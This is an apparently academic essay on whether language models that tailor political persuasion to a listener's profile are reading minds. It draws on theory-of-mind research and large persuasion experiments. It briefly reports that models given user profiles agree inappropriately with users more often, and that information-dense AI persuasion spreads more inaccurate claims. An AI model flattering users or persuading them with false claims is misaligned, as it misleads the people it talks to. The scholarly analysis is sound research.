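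*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) applies the same method to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users when it shouldn't. Giving models the user's profile raised inappropriate agreement by 5 to 12 percentage points, depending on the type of question. Pairing one person's profile with another person's questions raised it by only 0.35 points, which was not significant. The content of the profiles evidently mattered, but the models could have used it without representing anyone's beliefs.

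Moore and colleagues built a test of persuasion in which a profile of the listener doesn't help. The persuader has to get a target to choose the persuader's preferred policy proposal out of three by revealing facts about the proposals. The researchers varied the target's values at random, so no group label predicts them, and arranged the facts so that revealing all of them leads the target to choose a proposal the persuader doesn't want. In the "hidden" condition, the persuader doesn't know what the target values or already knows, and has to ask. The target answers truthfully but volunteers nothing. In the "revealed" condition, the persuader has this information from the start. Comparing the two conditions separates the ability to find out what someone thinks from the ability to use that information.

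In Moore and colleagues' first experiment, the target was a program that responded only to relevant facts, because a human might also yield to rhetoric. They treat above-chance success in the hidden condition as the sign of planning theory of mind, which means finding out what someone thinks and using a causal understanding of it to plan how to change it. A skeptic could still argue that a model succeeded by following a script in which it asks what the target cares about and then mentions the facts that match. Failure is also ambiguous, because a model might be able to use the target's beliefs well but not ask about them.

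Surprising replies test whether a persuader can revise what it has inferred about someone. Suppose Ruth responds to the refund plan by saying she doesn't want a refund and would rather have a strict new agency to police polluters. A persuader following the group policy would move on to whatever else Republicans tend to like, while one following the individual policy would drop the argument that the tax needs no new agency. Andrews similarly proposed giving chimpanzees a chance to look for explanations of odd behavior instead of asking them to predict it. Buckner's criterion for representing a mental state also depends on revision. He asks whether an animal can learn new evidence for that state and come to track it better.

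Language models respond to the text they have just received, so an apt reply to Ruth might show only that the model had processed her last sentence. Researchers could check whether the change lasts by later raising a different question to which her view of agencies is relevant, without anyone mentioning that view. They could also have Ruth attribute the same opinion to her brother. A persuader that keeps track of what Ruth thinks should then keep using the same arguments with her, while one that reacts to the words may switch.

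The remaining test has no close equivalent in the animal research. Halina notes that researchers can't directly observe the variable an animal might use to track another's mental state, so they rely on behavior. Researchers with access to a language model's internal activity can look for a pattern that accompanies "this listener expects waste" and then alter it, leaving the text of the conversation unchanged. This could distinguish the two persuaders that send identical messages to each age group. If the model infers values from age, changing its record of the listener's values should change the message even if the recorded age stays the same. If it uses a table, the change should not affect the message.

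Even with a positive result, the pattern might represent "the refund argument works here" rather than anything about Ruth. If it does represent her belief, altering it should also change the model's answers to other questions about her, such as how she would vote on a new road or which objection she would raise first. If researchers find no such pattern, the model may not have one, or it may store the information in a form they didn't look for.

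## What theories of mindreading say about persuading from a group profile

The third step of the argument is that fitting a message to a person requires attributing beliefs and values to them. In the debates, GPT-4 had six facts about its opponent, nearly all of them group memberships, and it may have used them to choose its arguments. Whether that would count as mindreading depends on how GPT-4 gets from a fact such as "Republican" to an argument, and on what mindreading is, which psychologists and philosophers dispute.

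### Causal and associative theory of mind

A persuader with an associative theory of mind has learned how often one observable thing goes with another. For example, it may have learned that Republicans who hear the refund argument for a carbon tax tend to become more favorable to the tax. It then has an estimate of P(*agrees* | *Republican*, *refund argument*), the probability that a listener agrees given the listener's party and the message. A persuader with a causal theory of mind represents the mental states that link the listener's party and the message to the response. In its model, Republicans tend to oppose the tax because they expect the government to waste money, and the refund argument works by removing that reason.

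Both persuaders may send Ruth the refund argument, but the one with a causal model can also predict how she will respond to messages that nobody has tried. If Ruth opposes the tax because she expects waste, a plan to cut income tax by the same amount should reassure her too, since the government would have no extra money to waste. A persuader that knows only how Republicans have responded to refunds has no particular reason to expect this. The causal model also lets a persuader infer beliefs from behavior. If Ruth still opposes the tax after hearing that households will get all the money, she probably has some other objection.

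Psychologists sometimes test for causal understanding by asking for explanations. Moore and colleagues describe the "strange stories" task, in which participants explain why characters behaved as they did in complicated social scenes, including bluffs and sarcasm. Participants succeed only if they cite mental states as reasons or causes. A good explanation is weaker evidence of causal understanding when it comes from a language model, because the model's training data probably included many similar explanations.

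We can't tell whether a persuader is using causal theory of mind from what is in its profile of the listener. A persuader that is given the listener's preferences may just look for facts that match, assuming that people endorse whatever best satisfies their preferences. Moore and colleagues count this as associative, even though it uses information about the listener's own values. A persuader that is given only Ruth's party, on the other hand, may have a detailed causal model of what Republicans think.

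### What counts as mindreading

According to theory-theory, people understand one another by using something like a scientific theory. The psychologists Alison Gopnik and Henry Wellman argued in 1992 that people posit beliefs and desires to explain behavior, just as scientists posit things they can't observe, such as gravity and viruses, to explain what they can. Saxe (2005), in *Against Simulation*, adds that people could build such a theory from observation, inference and instruction, possibly on top of some innate concepts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory* retells the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars's story of how people might have begun explaining behavior this way. In the story, our imaginary ancestors talk only about behavior until one of them, Jones, proposes that people have inner episodes resembling speech that can explain what they do.

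The philosopher Westra (2019), in *Stereotypes, Theory of Mind, and the Action-Prediction Hierarchy*, points out that stereotypes fit naturally into theory-theory because the theory a mindreader uses can include generalizations about groups. "Republicans distrust government programs" can serve as a premise about Ruth, just as "people who skip lunch get hungry" can. Persuading her from a group profile therefore counts as mindreading if the persuader infers what she believes and uses that to choose its message, but not if it goes directly from "Republican" to an argument about free enterprise.

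Simulation theory is the main rival. In its stronger forms, as Saxe explains, people predict others by using their own minds as a model, without needing a theory of psychology or even any concepts of mental states. To predict whether Ruth will support the tax, a simulator imagines what they would decide in her position and expects her to decide the same. In the philosopher Robert Gordon's version, the simulator first assumes that the other person sees things the same way, and adjusts that assumption when a prediction fails.

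A group profile is less obviously useful to a simulator, because facts about Republicans are not facts about the simulator's own mind. Westra suggests that a stereotype might supply the beliefs and desires that the simulator pretends to have, but he notes that this would make the theory a hybrid rather than pure simulation. The philosopher Alvin Goldman defends a hybrid of this kind, in which people simulate but also rely on generalizations. On the hybrid view, a persuader is mindreading if it uses the profile to pretend to be a typical Republican and finds out which argument would persuade it in that role.

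A language model could do something similar by answering as a 58-year-old Republican would and then choosing an argument that suits the answer. Zhong and colleagues used a comparable method when they had models answer survey questions from demographic profiles. But simulation is supposed to work because human minds are much alike, and a language model may not reason as Ruth does. If it doesn't, its answer is reliable only to the extent that it learned from its training text how people like her reason. Relying on that learning is closer to using a theory, or a set of associations, than to using one's own mind as a model.

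The psychologist Ian Apperly and the philosopher Stephen Butterfill propose that people have two systems for mindreading, one fast and automatic, the other slow and effortful. In their account of a minimal theory of mind, the fast system tracks what they call registration, which is simpler than belief, and doesn't represent beliefs as such. Registration is a relation between a person, an object and the place where the person last came across it. It is enough to predict that Sally will look in the basket. But Ruth's expectation that the government will waste the money isn't about where an object is, so only the slow system could represent it.

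Moore and colleagues suggest that their distinction between associative and causal theory of mind lines up with this one between fast and slow systems, but the match is loose. A registration works partly like a belief, since it can be out of date and lead someone to the wrong place. A link from "Republican" to an argument about free enterprise, however, doesn't represent how the world seems to the listener, so a persuader that relied only on such links would be using neither system.

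Daniel Dennett offers a different kind of theory, called interpretivism, in which something has certain beliefs if we can reliably predict what it will do by treating it as a rational agent with those beliefs. He calls treating it this way taking the "intentional stance". To take this stance toward Ruth, we work out what someone in her position ought to believe and want, then predict that she will act rationally on those beliefs and desires. A group profile helps because it describes part of her position.

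Interpretivism also applies to the persuader. On this view, GPT-4 attributed distrust of government to its opponent if assuming that it did helps us predict GPT-4's behavior across many situations. One suitable argument is weak evidence of this, because we could predict it equally well by assuming only that GPT-4 uses that argument with Republicans. The evidence would be stronger if GPT-4 could also predict which newspaper editorials would annoy this opponent and what might change the opponent's mind about unrelated programs. An interpretivist wouldn't need to find a record of the opponent's beliefs inside the model. Critics can object that a vast table of prepared answers would then also qualify as a mindreader.

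Pluralists, including the philosophers Kristin Andrews and Shannon Spaulding, hold that attributing beliefs is one of several ways people understand each other. We expect strangers to join the back of a line because that is the rule, usually without considering what they want. We also predict people from their character traits, their past behavior and the groups they belong to. Westra describes a version of this view by Fiebich and Coltheart in which stereotypes work by association, so we can use them to predict what people will do without any idea of what they believe. The simplest associations link a group, a situation and a behavior, such as police officers, donut shops and eating donuts. Others include a trait, so someone who associates uncles with generosity, and generosity with large tips, will expect an uncle to tip well.

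If GPT-4 chose its arguments this way, it was using a normal method of social understanding but wasn't mindreading. Pluralism therefore gives the clearest reason to reject the third step. But pluralists don't all hold that stereotyping excludes mindreading. As Westra notes, Andrews writes in one place that stereotypes let us predict behavior without attributing beliefs or desires, and in another that they give us expectations about people's beliefs. Spaulding thinks people sometimes use stereotypes to attribute mental states quickly, when speed matters more to them than accuracy.

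None of these theories supports the third step as it stands. They describe how people understand one another, whereas the third step is about what anything must do to fit a message to a person. A theory-theorist can consistently hold that people choose arguments by reasoning about beliefs and that a machine could choose the same arguments without that reasoning.

### When the profile is missing or wrong

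The theories lead to different expectations about what happens when a persuader has no profile or a misleading one. The table shows what to expect from a persuader that works as each theory describes, though the theorists weren't writing about personalized messages.

| Theory | No profile | Misleading profile |
|---|---|---|
| Theory-theory | Infers beliefs from what the listener says and from what people in general think | Infers the wrong belief and chooses a message to suit it, until the listener's replies count against it |
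| Simulation | Assumes that the listener thinks as the persuader does | Pretends to be the wrong person, and its errors lean toward its own opinions |
| Two systems | Has to work out the listener's views slowly, from the conversation | Makes the same errors as under theory-theory, and is slower to correct them when busy |
| Interpretivism | Works out what a sensible person in the listener's position would think | Mistakes the listener's position, so its predictions fail until it finds a better interpretation |
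| Pluralism, with the stereotype as an association | Uses another method, such as social norms | Sends a message that suits the wrong group, with no attributed belief for the listener to contradict |

Simulation theory leads to the most distinctive expectation, that a persuader with no information about the listener will project its own views onto them. Ames (2004) reported studies in which people projected their own mental states onto someone who seemed similar to them, but relied on a group stereotype when the person seemed different. If persuaders do the same, a group profile would matter most when the listener is unlike the persuader.

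Ishii and Takezawa (2017), in *Strategies for the inference of mental states*, tried to replicate that pattern four times, and each attempt produced evidence against it. Their participants projected consistently, however similar the other person seemed. The results don't settle how much participants also used stereotypes, but they undermine the idea that people switch between projection and stereotyping depending on similarity.

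We could also test for projection in language models. If a model projects, removing the profile should shift its assumptions about the listener toward the opinions it gives when asked for its own. If it relies instead on what most people think, those assumptions shouldn't depend on its stated opinions. Telling the two apart would require topics on which the model's stated opinion differs from the public's.

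### Stereotypes as part of mindreading

Westra argues that stereotyping is usually a stage in attributing mental states, whereas so far we have treated the stereotype and the attributed belief as alternatives, or at least as separable. He starts from the ambiguity of behavior. If Ruth frowns when someone mentions a carbon tax, she may think the climate isn't changing, expect the government to waste the money, or consider the tax too weak. An observer needs background knowledge to tell which. This can be knowledge of Ruth herself if the observer is a friend, but a stranger often has to rely on knowledge of her group.

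Westra's evidence comes from experiments in which people interpret the same behavior differently depending on who they think is doing it. In one, Condry and Ross showed college students videos of children playing roughly in the snow, in jackets that hid their sex, and varied only whether the children were labeled boys or girls. Students who believed they were watching two boys rated the play as less aggressive than students who believed at least one child was a girl. In another, Sagar and Schofield showed sixth-graders ambiguous incidents, such as one student bumping into another in a hallway. The children rated the same actions as meaner and more threatening when a Black student performed them than when a white student did.

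Westra takes these results as evidence against the pluralist idea that stereotyping bypasses mental states, since if it did, stereotypes shouldn't change the intentions that people attribute. But "aggressive" and "mean" can describe an action as well as an intention. Westra similarly concedes that children in a related experiment may have associated race directly with wrongdoing, although he thinks this implausible given what children understand about intentions. Even if he is right, the experiments show only that stereotypes can feed into mindreading. The third step requires that stereotypes do so whenever a persuader uses one.

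In *Character and theory of mind*, Westra argues that theorists have traditionally concentrated on beliefs and desires, although people also use character traits to predict behavior. He proposes a hierarchy with traits at the top because we expect them to last, whereas a belief can change when someone hears new information, and a desire for coffee ends once we drink a cup. A stereotype assigns traits to a group. We then infer likely beliefs and desires from those traits, infer intentions from the beliefs and desires, and predict behavior from the intentions. If we think a business partner is greedy, we infer that she wants wealth and so doesn't want to give up shares in the company, and we read her furrowed brow in a negotiation as reluctance rather than thought.

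Many of the traits in this research concern how warm or competent a group seems, which would be little help in choosing an argument about a carbon tax. Political stereotypes are unusual because they often include opinions. A persuader can expect Republicans to dislike new taxes without first inferring anything about their character. This makes the step from group to belief shorter than Westra's hierarchy suggests, and it may explain why the prompt in the debate experiment singled out political orientation. It is still consistent with Westra's main claim, since the persuader would be using a stereotype to attribute a belief.

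### How accurate stereotypes are about individuals

Stereotypes can also help people guess more accurately what someone is thinking. Lewis, Hodges and colleagues (2012), in *Reading Between the Minds*, tested this with videos of 14 women talking about recently having their first child. Immediately after her interview, each woman had watched the recording and reported what she remembered thinking at particular moments. The researchers showed the videos to 161 undergraduates, pausing at those moments to ask what the woman was thinking. Six coders compared the guesses with the reported thoughts, and the researchers converted the results to a scale from 0 to 100.

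Other coders rated how typical of new mothers each thought and each guess was, on a scale from 1 to 4. One woman's thought about how exhausting a newborn is scored 3.71, while another's thought that she had lost the person she was before having the baby scored 1.71. Guesses that fitted the stereotype were more accurate. For a thought of average typicality, each additional point of typicality in the guess was associated with about 7.3 more points of accuracy.

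A stereotype helped people understand a new mother only when she was thinking what new mothers typically think. We calculated the size of this effect from the coefficients that Lewis and colleagues report. When a thought was one point more typical than average, each extra point of typicality in the guess went with a gain of about 15.6 points in accuracy, compared with a loss of about 1 point when the thought was one point less typical than average.

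Overall accuracy was low, at 24.2 out of 100. To find out how much of it came from understanding the particular moment, the researchers also scored guesses against the wrong thoughts. Guesses averaged 20.3 when paired with a different thought from the same woman and 16.5 when paired with a thought from a different woman. A student who knew only what new mothers tend to think would therefore have earned roughly two-thirds of the average score. Lewis and colleagues conclude that most of the accuracy came from the stereotype of new mothers, and much less from knowing what a particular woman was thinking at a particular time.

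The researchers inferred stereotype use from the students' guesses rather than controlling it, and a student might have made a stereotypical guess because of something the woman had just said. To reduce this problem, they accounted for how easy each thought was to infer from the video, and the main pattern held. Hodges and Kezer (2021) also found that more stereotypical guesses were more accurate for Middle Eastern targets, perhaps because the stereotypes were less negative than the researchers had expected. But guesses that stayed close to what the person was saying aloud were more accurate too, so information about the individual also helped.

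These experiments make it harder to separate reading minds from knowing about groups, because the students were trying to say what someone was thinking and succeeded mostly by generalizing. If GPT-4 only generalizes, it is doing something people also do when they try to understand strangers. But the experiments also make accuracy a poor test of whether a persuader has understood an individual, since a persuader could be right about most listeners because most listeners are typical.

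### Whether evidence about the listener can correct the persuader

One reply to Westra preserves a difference between stereotyping and mindreading. Inferring Ruth's belief from her party is different from choosing a message directly from her party, because evidence about Ruth can correct the persuader's inference about her belief. If the persuader has only a link from "Republican" to the refund argument, nothing Ruth says about government gives the persuader a reason to change the message, since she is still a Republican.

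In Westra's own account, a stereotype makes some beliefs more probable in advance, and what the listener says can then correct that estimate. Suppose 70% of Republicans distrust government programs, so the persuader starts with a 70% probability that Ruth does. She then says that she wants a strict new agency to police polluters. Suppose 10% of Republicans who distrust government programs would say this, and 60% of the others would. Among 100 Republicans, 7 who distrust government programs would say it, and so would 18 who don't. The probability that Ruth distrusts government programs therefore falls to 7/25, or 28%, and the persuader should look for a different argument.

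The reply holds for a simple table with one message per group. A table with enough rows could also handle Ruth's answer, which is the behavior-rule problem again. But it would need a separate row for every later topic where her view of agencies matters.

Failing to correct the stereotype doesn't rule out mindreading either. Westra explains that anyone making predictions in a noisy world has to ignore some errors, because adjusting to every one would make later predictions worse. How many errors people ignore depends partly on what they stand to gain. Someone who expects to cooperate with Ruth has reason to notice when she doesn't fit the stereotype, while someone who doesn't care what she thinks may dismiss the evidence. Experience also matters. When McGlothlin and Killen showed ambiguous pictures to children at racially mixed schools, the children were no more likely to attribute harmful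 intentions to a Black child than to a white one.

The debates can't show whether GPT-4 could correct a stereotype, because participants often argued for views they didn't hold. A mindreader who knew this might also have kept to arguments typical of the opponent's party.

### What children's persuasion shows

Research on children gives the third step its best empirical support. Bartsch and London (2000), Slaughter and colleagues (2013) and Peterson and colleagues (2018) all connect children's skill at persuasion with their theory of mind. In the tasks Moore and colleagues describe, a child has to choose an argument that suits what another person believes and prefers. For example, if a parent refuses to get a dog because dogs are dirty, the child should offer to bathe it. Promising that the dog won't bite would answer an objection the parent doesn't have.

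Understanding beliefs plausibly helps children make such choices. But persuasion and theory of mind could also both improve because children get older and their language develops. Peterson and colleagues included children whose theory of mind was delayed, which helps separate the contribution of theory of mind from that of age. Moore and colleagues also note that the tasks often ask children to choose between only a few arguments and are too simple to reveal differences among adults.

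The developmental claim is also weaker than the third step. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?*, describe it as a suggestion that successful persuasion will *often* be sensitive to the other person's mental states, which allows for persuasion that isn't. Adults may not rely much on such sensitivity. In their later paper, Moore and colleagues propose that reasoning causally about someone's mind takes effort, so people do it selectively and otherwise use familiar arguments and rules of thumb.

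The connection found in children may not extend to a system that learned to persuade from text. A child who knows only a few arguments has to work out which one will appeal to a parent, and understanding what the parent believes is one of the few ways to do that. A language model was trained on arguments by millions of people who had already thought about their audiences. When a campaign writer worked out that voters who expected waste would like refunds, the model could learn that pattern from the writer's text without repeating the mindreading behind it.

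Children also learn differently, by trying to change people's minds and seeing what happens, which gives them evidence about causes. Moore and colleagues suggest that adults who persuade by association may have relied on such experiments earlier in life to learn which associations matter. If so, a person's associations are indirect evidence of causal understanding. A model can acquire the same associations from what other people wrote, so they are not evidence that it ever had that understanding.

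A language model could still learn a causal theory of mind from text. Saxe lists instruction as one way people could acquire a theory of psychology, and written language is full of it. Novels, advice columns and court reports explain behavior by what someone believed or wanted. A language model that learned to predict such text might also have learned a causal theory, because the theory would help it predict new cases.

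The developmental research would bear on language models only if researchers found the same connection in them. They could test whether models that score higher on mindreading tests gain more persuasiveness from a profile, while controlling for general ability, which could raise both scores in models as age does in children. They would also need listeners who differ from their groups, because a model could persuade typical members just as well using group associations.

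## How much personal information adds in larger experiments

Whether stereotyping counts as mindreading matters to the argument only if personal information makes a persuader more effective. The GPT-4 debates did not settle this, because their results were consistent with anything from a slight loss of persuasiveness to a large gain. Hackenburg and colleagues ran three experiments in which 19 language models discussed 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 participants, a large enough sample to narrow that range considerably.

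### What the profiles contained

Before the conversation, each participant rated a policy on three 100-point scales and wrote down their reasons. The researchers then decided at random whether the model would receive personal information. They tried three methods of personalization.

The simplest method was to put the information in the model's prompt. In the first experiment, the prompt quoted the participant's written reasons and asked for replies tailored to them. (The researchers write that it also included the participant's initial rating, but the prompt they printed contains only the reasons.) In the other two experiments, the prompt contained the reasons, the rating and nine more facts about the participant: age, gender, education, ideology, party, political knowledge, trust in AI, confidence in their initial opinion and how important they considered the issue.

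Another method was fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on selected examples. The researchers trained open-source models to imitate 9,270 conversations from the first experiment, chosen because the people being persuaded had changed their minds more than their starting views and demographics predicted. In about half of these conversations the persuader had personal information, so the examples also showed how to use it.

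The third method used a reward model, a second model that scores possible replies. The researchers trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a participant's view would move. At each turn the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies, and the participant saw only the highest-scoring one. With personalization switched on, the reward model also had the participant's profile. This comes close to the individual policy described earlier, because it estimates how each message would affect a particular listener.

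All three methods therefore supplied information about the listener's beliefs, which the debate profiles lacked. If AI persuades mainly by fitting arguments to what an individual believes, this information should have helped a great deal. However, no condition supplied demographic facts alone, so the experiments can't show how much those facts would add by themselves.

### The size of the gain

Without personal information, a conversation moved people 8.5 points further than the control condition did. Personal information added 0.43 points (interval 0.22 to 0.64), an increase of about 5%.

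The average combines 11 comparisons. In the table, "research-tuned" models are open-source models that the researchers trained for conversation, and "developer-tuned" models, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, are models that their developers had already trained for conversation.

| Experiment | Models | Method | Gain in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, first conversation | Research-tuned | Prompt | +0.06 | −0.54 to 0.66 |
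| 1, first conversation | Developer-tuned | Prompt | −0.06 | −0.77 to 0.65 |
| 1, second conversation | GPT-4o | Prompt | +0.62 | 0.23 to 1.01 |
| 2 | Research-tuned | Prompt | +0.25 | −0.43 to 0.93 |
| 2 | Research-tuned | Fine-tuning | +0.02 | −0.81 to 0.85 |
| 2 | Research-tuned | Reward model | +0.89 | 0.02 to 1.77 |
| 2 | Research-tuned | Fine-tuning and reward model | +0.94 | 0.06 to 1.81 |
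| 2 | Developer-tuned | Prompt | −0.20 | −1.55 to 1.16 |
| 2 | Developer-tuned | Reward model | +0.78 | −0.60 to 2.17 |
| 3 | Developer-tuned | Prompt | +0.77 | 0.12 to 1.42 |
| 3 | Developer-tuned | Reward model | +0.35 | −0.32 to 1.01 |

No estimate exceeds 1 point, although several intervals extend beyond it. Only four of the eleven intervals exclude zero. By our calculation from the published standard errors, the estimates vary about as much as they would by chance if the true gain were the same everywhere, so we shouldn't conclude that personalization worked in those four cases and failed in the other seven.

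The longer profiles also did little better than the short one. If we pool only the comparisons that relied on the prompt, the gain is about 0.36 points in the first experiment and 0.45 in the other two, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The models and issues changed between experiments, so this is only a rough comparison, but it gives no sign that adding age, party and other details to a person's stated reasons made much difference.

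Personal information did make the models more persuasive, so the first step of the argument holds. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even small effects can matter when a persuader reaches very many people. But about 95% of the effect of a personalized conversation was there without the profile, so that 95% can't support the later steps of the argument, which require that the AI used the profile to model the listener's mind.

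### Information density and its cost in accuracy

The researchers randomly assigned one of eight persuasion strategies to each conversation. Telling the model to provide facts and evidence moved people 2.29 points further than simply telling it to be as persuasive as possible, about five times the gain from personalization. Two strategies that require close attention to the individual did worse than the instruction to be as persuasive as possible. These were deep canvassing, in which the model draws out the listener's views before arguing, and moral reframing, in which it connects the issue to the listener's own moral values.

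Training for persuasion helped some models more than others. Selecting replies with the reward model added 2.32 points for the research-tuned models, and it raised the effect of the smallest one tested this way by 51%, from 5.9 points to 9.0. It added only 0.63 points for the developer-tuned models, not much more than personalization did. Those models were already more persuasive, and the researchers suggest that their draft replies were too similar for selection to help much. The developer's own training made a bigger difference. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.50 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version.

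To explain these differences, Hackenburg and colleagues measured information density, the number of fact-checkable claims a model made in a conversation. They used GPT-4o to count the claims and compared a sample of its counts with those of professional fact-checkers. The newer GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation under the information strategy and fewer than 10 under the other strategies. Across strategies, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 points more persuasion. The researchers estimate that information density explains 44% of the variation in persuasion across all their conditions, and 75% among the developer-tuned models.

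But they randomized the strategies, not the number of claims. An instruction to give evidence may also make a model sound more confident or organize its case better, and either could persuade people. The correlation between density and persuasion across strategies was 0.77, but its interval runs from 0.09 to 0.99.

The extra claims were also less reliable. With the newer GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate under the information strategy, compared with 78% under the other strategies. The false claims seem to have been a byproduct of making so many claims, because explicitly telling a Llama model to invent evidence did not make it more persuasive.

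The information strategy is generic persuasion, but it still involves assumptions about minds. The instruction to "focus on NEW information that they are unlikely to be aware of" required the model to estimate what a listener would already know, though it could base that estimate on what most people know.

### Why the profile added so little

Hackenburg and colleagues take the small gain as support for theories in which persuasive effects vary little from person to person. They cite research, including Alexander Coppock's book *Persuasion in Parallel* (2022), showing that new information shifts political attitudes in the direction it supports, largely regardless of people's demographics or starting beliefs. For example, if Republicans and Democrats each moved five points toward supporting a carbon tax after reading the same facts, they would remain as far apart as before, but the same message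 would have persuaded both groups.

In these experiments, across an average mix of conditions, people who initially disagreed with the policy moved 15.2 points, compared with 9.4 for everyone. They had more room to move, but that doesn't mean they needed a different message. In *Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting* (2023), Tappin and colleagues examined what campaigns gain from tailoring their messages. Hackenburg and colleagues place the paper among studies that found limited, context-dependent or no benefits.

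The other possibility is that the models used the profiles badly. The reward model was the most serious attempt to use them well, but it picked only among drafts written under a single strategy, so it could not switch from statistics to a story for a listener who would have preferred a story. The researchers expect that selecting across strategies would work better.

The models without a profile could also learn about the listener during the conversation, since conversations averaged seven turns and gave participants plenty of chances to explain what they thought. The experiments therefore measure what a model gains by having someone's reasons in advance, compared with finding them out or doing without. In both rounds of the first experiment, and under all eight strategies, participants sent slightly fewer messages when the model had their reasons from the start (0.1 to 0.5 fewer on average).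 The model may have needed to ask less, although participants might equally have lost interest sooner.

Single messages would remove this complication, because the model gets no replies to learn from. The researchers randomized personalization for some single messages, but they analyzed it only in the conversations.

Information density may also explain why the profile adds little. Knowing the listener helps a persuader that can make only one point choose it well, but a persuader that can make 25 points does not have to choose. In the carbon tax example, if a campaign could send both messages and each person responded only to the one that suited them, everyone would move the full 10 points without the campaign knowing anything about them. If this is right, people may differ a good deal in what persuades them, and the profile still adds little because the model already covers most of the possibilities.

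### AI against expert human persuaders

Such a persuader should be able to beat skilled people without having a profile of the listener. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 listeners. The AI systems included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and they all used the information strategy in the experiments on policy. The article does not mention a profile in the AI's instructions, and none of the conditions varied personal information.

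| Human persuaders | AI's lead in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Prolific workers | 8.2 | 6.7 to 9.7 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 5.6 | 4.1 to 7.1 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 4.6 | 3.1 to 6.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 | 4.3 to 7.5 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours researching them and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. In a separate experiment, listeners who could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children gave about 15 pence more after talking with Claude than after talking with a professional canvasser. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect, 7.3 points at first, was no longer detectable.

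Human persuaders did not clearly benefit from attending to the listener. In 71% of their conversations, they said they had relied more on stories, the listener's values, or open questions and listening than on facts. Those conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-based ones. This is weaker evidence than a randomized comparison, because persuaders chose their own approach and may have described it inaccurately.

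The AI's lead was also fairly uniform. The researchers divided listeners in 14 ways, such as by demographics and politics, producing 49 groups. The lead ranged from 3.3 to 9.0 points across these groups and was significant in 45 of them. It varied significantly only with the listener's starting attitude and knowledge of the issue. This fits the idea that much the same approach works on most people, but it doesn't establish that the same argument was best in every group, because the study compared AI with human persuaders in each group.

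To find out where the lead came from, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed. It normally wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. Under these limits, the AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. It then did no better than debaters who had returned after eight hours of coaching on how the AI had beaten them (a difference of 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6).

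The researchers conclude that the AI's advantage comes from the volume of information it can deliver, but they say their data don't show why volume works. Each claim may persuade a little, a long list may simply look like a strong case, or more claims may make listeners more likely to come across one that suits them. The last is the explanation I gave for why a profile adds little.

But the number of claims doesn't explain why the coached debaters tied with the slowed AI. Coaching raised the debaters' claims by about 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, which implies that they made only four or five. The AI made more than twice as many. Judging by how much persuasiveness it lost when its claims fell from 37 to 12, it should have led the debaters by three or four points. The debaters' claims were evidently more persuasive on average. They may have chosen stronger arguments, or ones better suited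 to the person they were talking to. The experiment can't separate these explanations, so reading the listener may still help a persuader who can make only a few claims.

### Why the GPT-4 debates suggested a larger gain

In the debates, the corrected estimate was that a profile raised GPT-4's odds of persuading someone by about 49%, which is equivalent to 0.22 standard deviations. The standard errors in the large experiments imply that final ratings had a standard deviation of about 16 points among people with the same initial rating. A gain of 0.43 points is therefore about 0.027 standard deviations, or a rise of roughly 5% in the odds. The debate estimate is still about eight times as large after conversion, so the difference in outcome scales accounts for little of the gap.

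Chance could account for all of it, because an increase of 5% lies inside the interval from the debates. With about 150 listeners in each group, only an estimated increase of about 53% or more would have been significant. If the true gain was 5%, the debates could have detected it only by overestimating it tenfold. Reliably detecting a gain that small would take more than 20,000 listeners in each group.

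The format of the debates may also have made a profile more useful. GPT-4 had one or two sentences at each of three stages, so it had to choose its points. It also learned little from its opponents, who were often defending views they didn't hold. Researchers could test this by giving profiles both to a slowed AI, like the one that tied with the coached debaters, and to an AI writing at full length, then comparing the gains.

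The comparison without a profile was also weaker in the debates, because only the personalized prompt told GPT-4 to find arguments likely to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues made persuasion the primary goal in both conditions, which left less for the profile to add. But if weak persuaders generally gained more from a profile, personalized prompts should have helped the research-tuned models more than the stronger developer-tuned ones, and the table shows no such pattern. Weaker models may also be worse at using a profile, though, which could hide the pattern.

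A difference between models is the least likely explanation. The large experiments didn't include the version of GPT-4 used in the debates, but they did include its successors. If GPT-4 was very good at using personal information, its successors probably wouldn't have lost most of that ability.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 estimates from seven studies and found almost no average difference between AI and human persuaders (0.02 standard deviations). Only one of the 12 estimates involved personalization, and it came from the GPT-4 debates, so the average can't show what a profile adds.

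Studies outside politics have found both small and larger effects. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to a language model about relationships every day for five days. Repeated use did more than personalization to change how competent, useful and close the model seemed, but personalization affected how people sought advice and shared information. The trial didn't test whether the model could change anyone's mind on an issue.

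Akbulut and colleagues also describe work by Matz and colleagues (2024), who found that messages ChatGPT tailored to people's psychological profiles, such as their personality traits, had more influence than untailored ones. The outcomes included how persuasive people found the messages and how much they were willing to pay or donate. The tailored texts in *Successive Training Stages* were also single messages, but they did no better than neutral ones, even though a profile might be expected to help more in a single message, which has room for only a few arguments, than in a long conversation.

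## Wrong profiles, stated beliefs and the appearance of tailoring

The average gain in the large political experiments was 0.43 percentage points, but this doesn't show that the content of the profiles produced the gain, which the second step of the argument requires. Testing messages based on false profiles can help settle this, but only if researchers also compare them with generic messages.

### What a false profile can show

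Suppose a model argues for a carbon tax to three groups. It sends the first a generic message, tailors messages to the second using their correct profiles, and tailors messages to the third using false profiles. If both kinds of tailored message are equally persuasive and more persuasive than the generic one, the instruction to tailor probably explains the gain.

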